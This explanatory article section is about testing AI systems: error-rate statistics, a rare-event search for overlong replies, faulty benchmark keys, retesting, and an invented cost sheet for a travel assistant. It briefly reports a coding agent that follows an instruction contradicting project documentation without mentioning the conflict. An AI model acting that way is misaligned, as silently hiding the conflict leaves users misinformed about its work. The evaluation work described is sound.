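| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

So 300 runs without an error can't show that the error rate is well below 1%. A model that answers a million questions a month could pass such a test and still get 10,000 of them wrong. If one error occurs in the 300 runs, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

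The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running ten questions 30 times each gives 300 runs, but a tester learns almost nothing from them about how the model would answer an eleventh question. A model with a systematic error could pass all 300 runs if none of the ten questions triggers the error. To estimate how often users will meet an error, the tester needs many different questions drawn from those users ask.

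### Searching for the rare cases

When ordinary sampling would take too many trials, a tester can search for bad cases while keeping track of how rare they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents such a method and uses it to measure how often a prompt makes a model give an extremely long or repetitive reply, which wastes computation. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

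The method adapts a technique that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and measure the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies marks a length that about one prompt in ten reaches.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce more, keeping a change only if the new reply also reaches that length.
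4. Repeat, raising the required length each time, until many of the replies reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target was a reply of 20,000 tokens. About one prompt in ten led to a reply of at least 878 tokens, one in a hundred to at least 1,719, and one in a thousand to at least 8,118. About a third of the prompts that reached 8,118 tokens also reached the target. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The search took 3,700 trials, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one reply that long.

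In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also estimated the rate by ordinary sampling, the two methods agreed. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much rarer events, where it couldn't be checked by ordinary sampling.

The probabilities don't apply to real users, because each prompt was a 40-token string that a program built from random numbers with the help of a second language model. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using a different second model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts and for finding examples of a failure that developers can try to fix.

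The method would be harder to apply to hallucinations, because it needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure, such as reply length. A birthday that is wrong by one day is as false as one that is wrong by six months, so scoring whether the date is true gives the search no intermediate values to follow. A count of unsupported claims in each reply might work better.

### When the test is wrong

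Some apparent errors are faults in the test. An earlier audit of τ-bench found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Every model was more accurate on these than on the full set, and measured calibration improved the most. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, presumably because a wrong key affects every run of a task in the same way.

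Errors in a benchmark matter more as models improve. About 3% of SimpleQA's entries may be wrong, and those entries could account for more than half of the failures of a model that is 95% accurate.

Checking a test's grading by rereading only the answers marked wrong biases the result in the model's favour, because it can find right answers that the test rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted. Wrongly accepted answers are common enough to matter. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A fair audit therefore also includes rereading a random sample of the answers marked right.

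### Dating a result and repeating it

A test result describes one system on one date. Kalai and colleagues give two different SimpleQA results for what seems to be the same model, gpt-5-thinking-mini. It abstained on 52% of questions in OpenAI's 2025 figures and on 63% in the 2026 paper, where they ran it through another company's service with default settings.

The software a model runs in can also affect its behavior. In one of Parikh's tests, a user gave a coding agent an instruction that contradicted the project's own documentation. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instruction without mentioning the conflict in three of six replies in Google's own tool and in all six in another tool. Six replies per tool are too few for a firm rate, but a report that named only the model would have hidden the difference.

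Providers can also change a model or its settings without telling anyone, so even a result for a named version may go out of date. Parikh therefore makes tests cheap enough to repeat on every release. He sends every model the same fixed prompts and, where he can, restricts replies to a single word that a program can score. The median cost was three cents per model, and tests of coding agents cost about two dollars each. For comparison, Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their SimpleQA experiment with four models.

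As with the Stanford retest, published prompts can end up in training data, so Parikh recommends running new prompts alongside the old ones. If a model improves on the old prompts but not on the new ones, it has probably learned the old prompts from its training data.

### A reporting sheet for one deployment

A hypothetical travel company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about cancellations. The assistant can pass a question to staff, but nobody checks the answers it gives. A right answer saves the company $4 and a wrong one costs it $36 on average, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 times the value of a right one, and the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. The company handles 50,000 questions a month. All figures in this example are invented.

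| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, documents and settings on 1 October 2026 |
| Questions | 1,000 drawn at random from September's, one per customer |
| Answer key | Two members of staff wrote it separately and settled 21 disagreements |
| First run | 820 right, 30 wrong, 150 passed to staff |
| Gain per question | $2.20 |
| Answers with a stated confidence of 95% or more | 686 right, 14 wrong |
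| Answers with a lower stated confidence | 134 right, 16 wrong |
| Five runs of each question | 760 questions right every time, 18 wrong every time |
| Same questions, reworded | 805 right, 41 wrong, 154 passed to staff; 70 results changed |
| 100 questions edited so that the right answer changes | 88 right, 9 wrong, 3 passed to staff |
| Cancellations for medical reasons (40 of the 1,000) | 24 right, 12 wrong, 4 passed to staff |
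| Promises of more than $500 that the company doesn't owe | None in 1,000; upper limit 0.3% |
| Next tests | 100 fixed questions every week, 100 new ones every month |

Suppose the company's previous assistant got 880 of the same questions right and 90 wrong, and declined to answer 30. It was more accurate (88% against 82%) but gained only $0.28 per question, because its errors cost nearly as much as its right answers saved.

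The new assistant is wrong on 3% of all questions and on 30% of those about medical cancellations. If the company sent all medical cancellation questions to staff, the gain would rise to about $2.54 per question. The company should confirm this gain on new questions, since it chose the rule after seeing these results. The assistant's lower-confidence answers are right 89% of the time, just under the threshold, so they earn the company nothing and staff could take those questions as well.

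Repeated runs can't fix the 18 questions that the assistant gets wrong every time, but a clearer document might.

The sheet can't show that large false promises are rare enough. An upper limit of 0.3% allows as many as 150 a month, and running each question five times doesn't produce 5,000 independent trials. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with different questions and no large false promises. The company would spend less by holding back any reply that mentions a refund above $500 until a staff member approves it.
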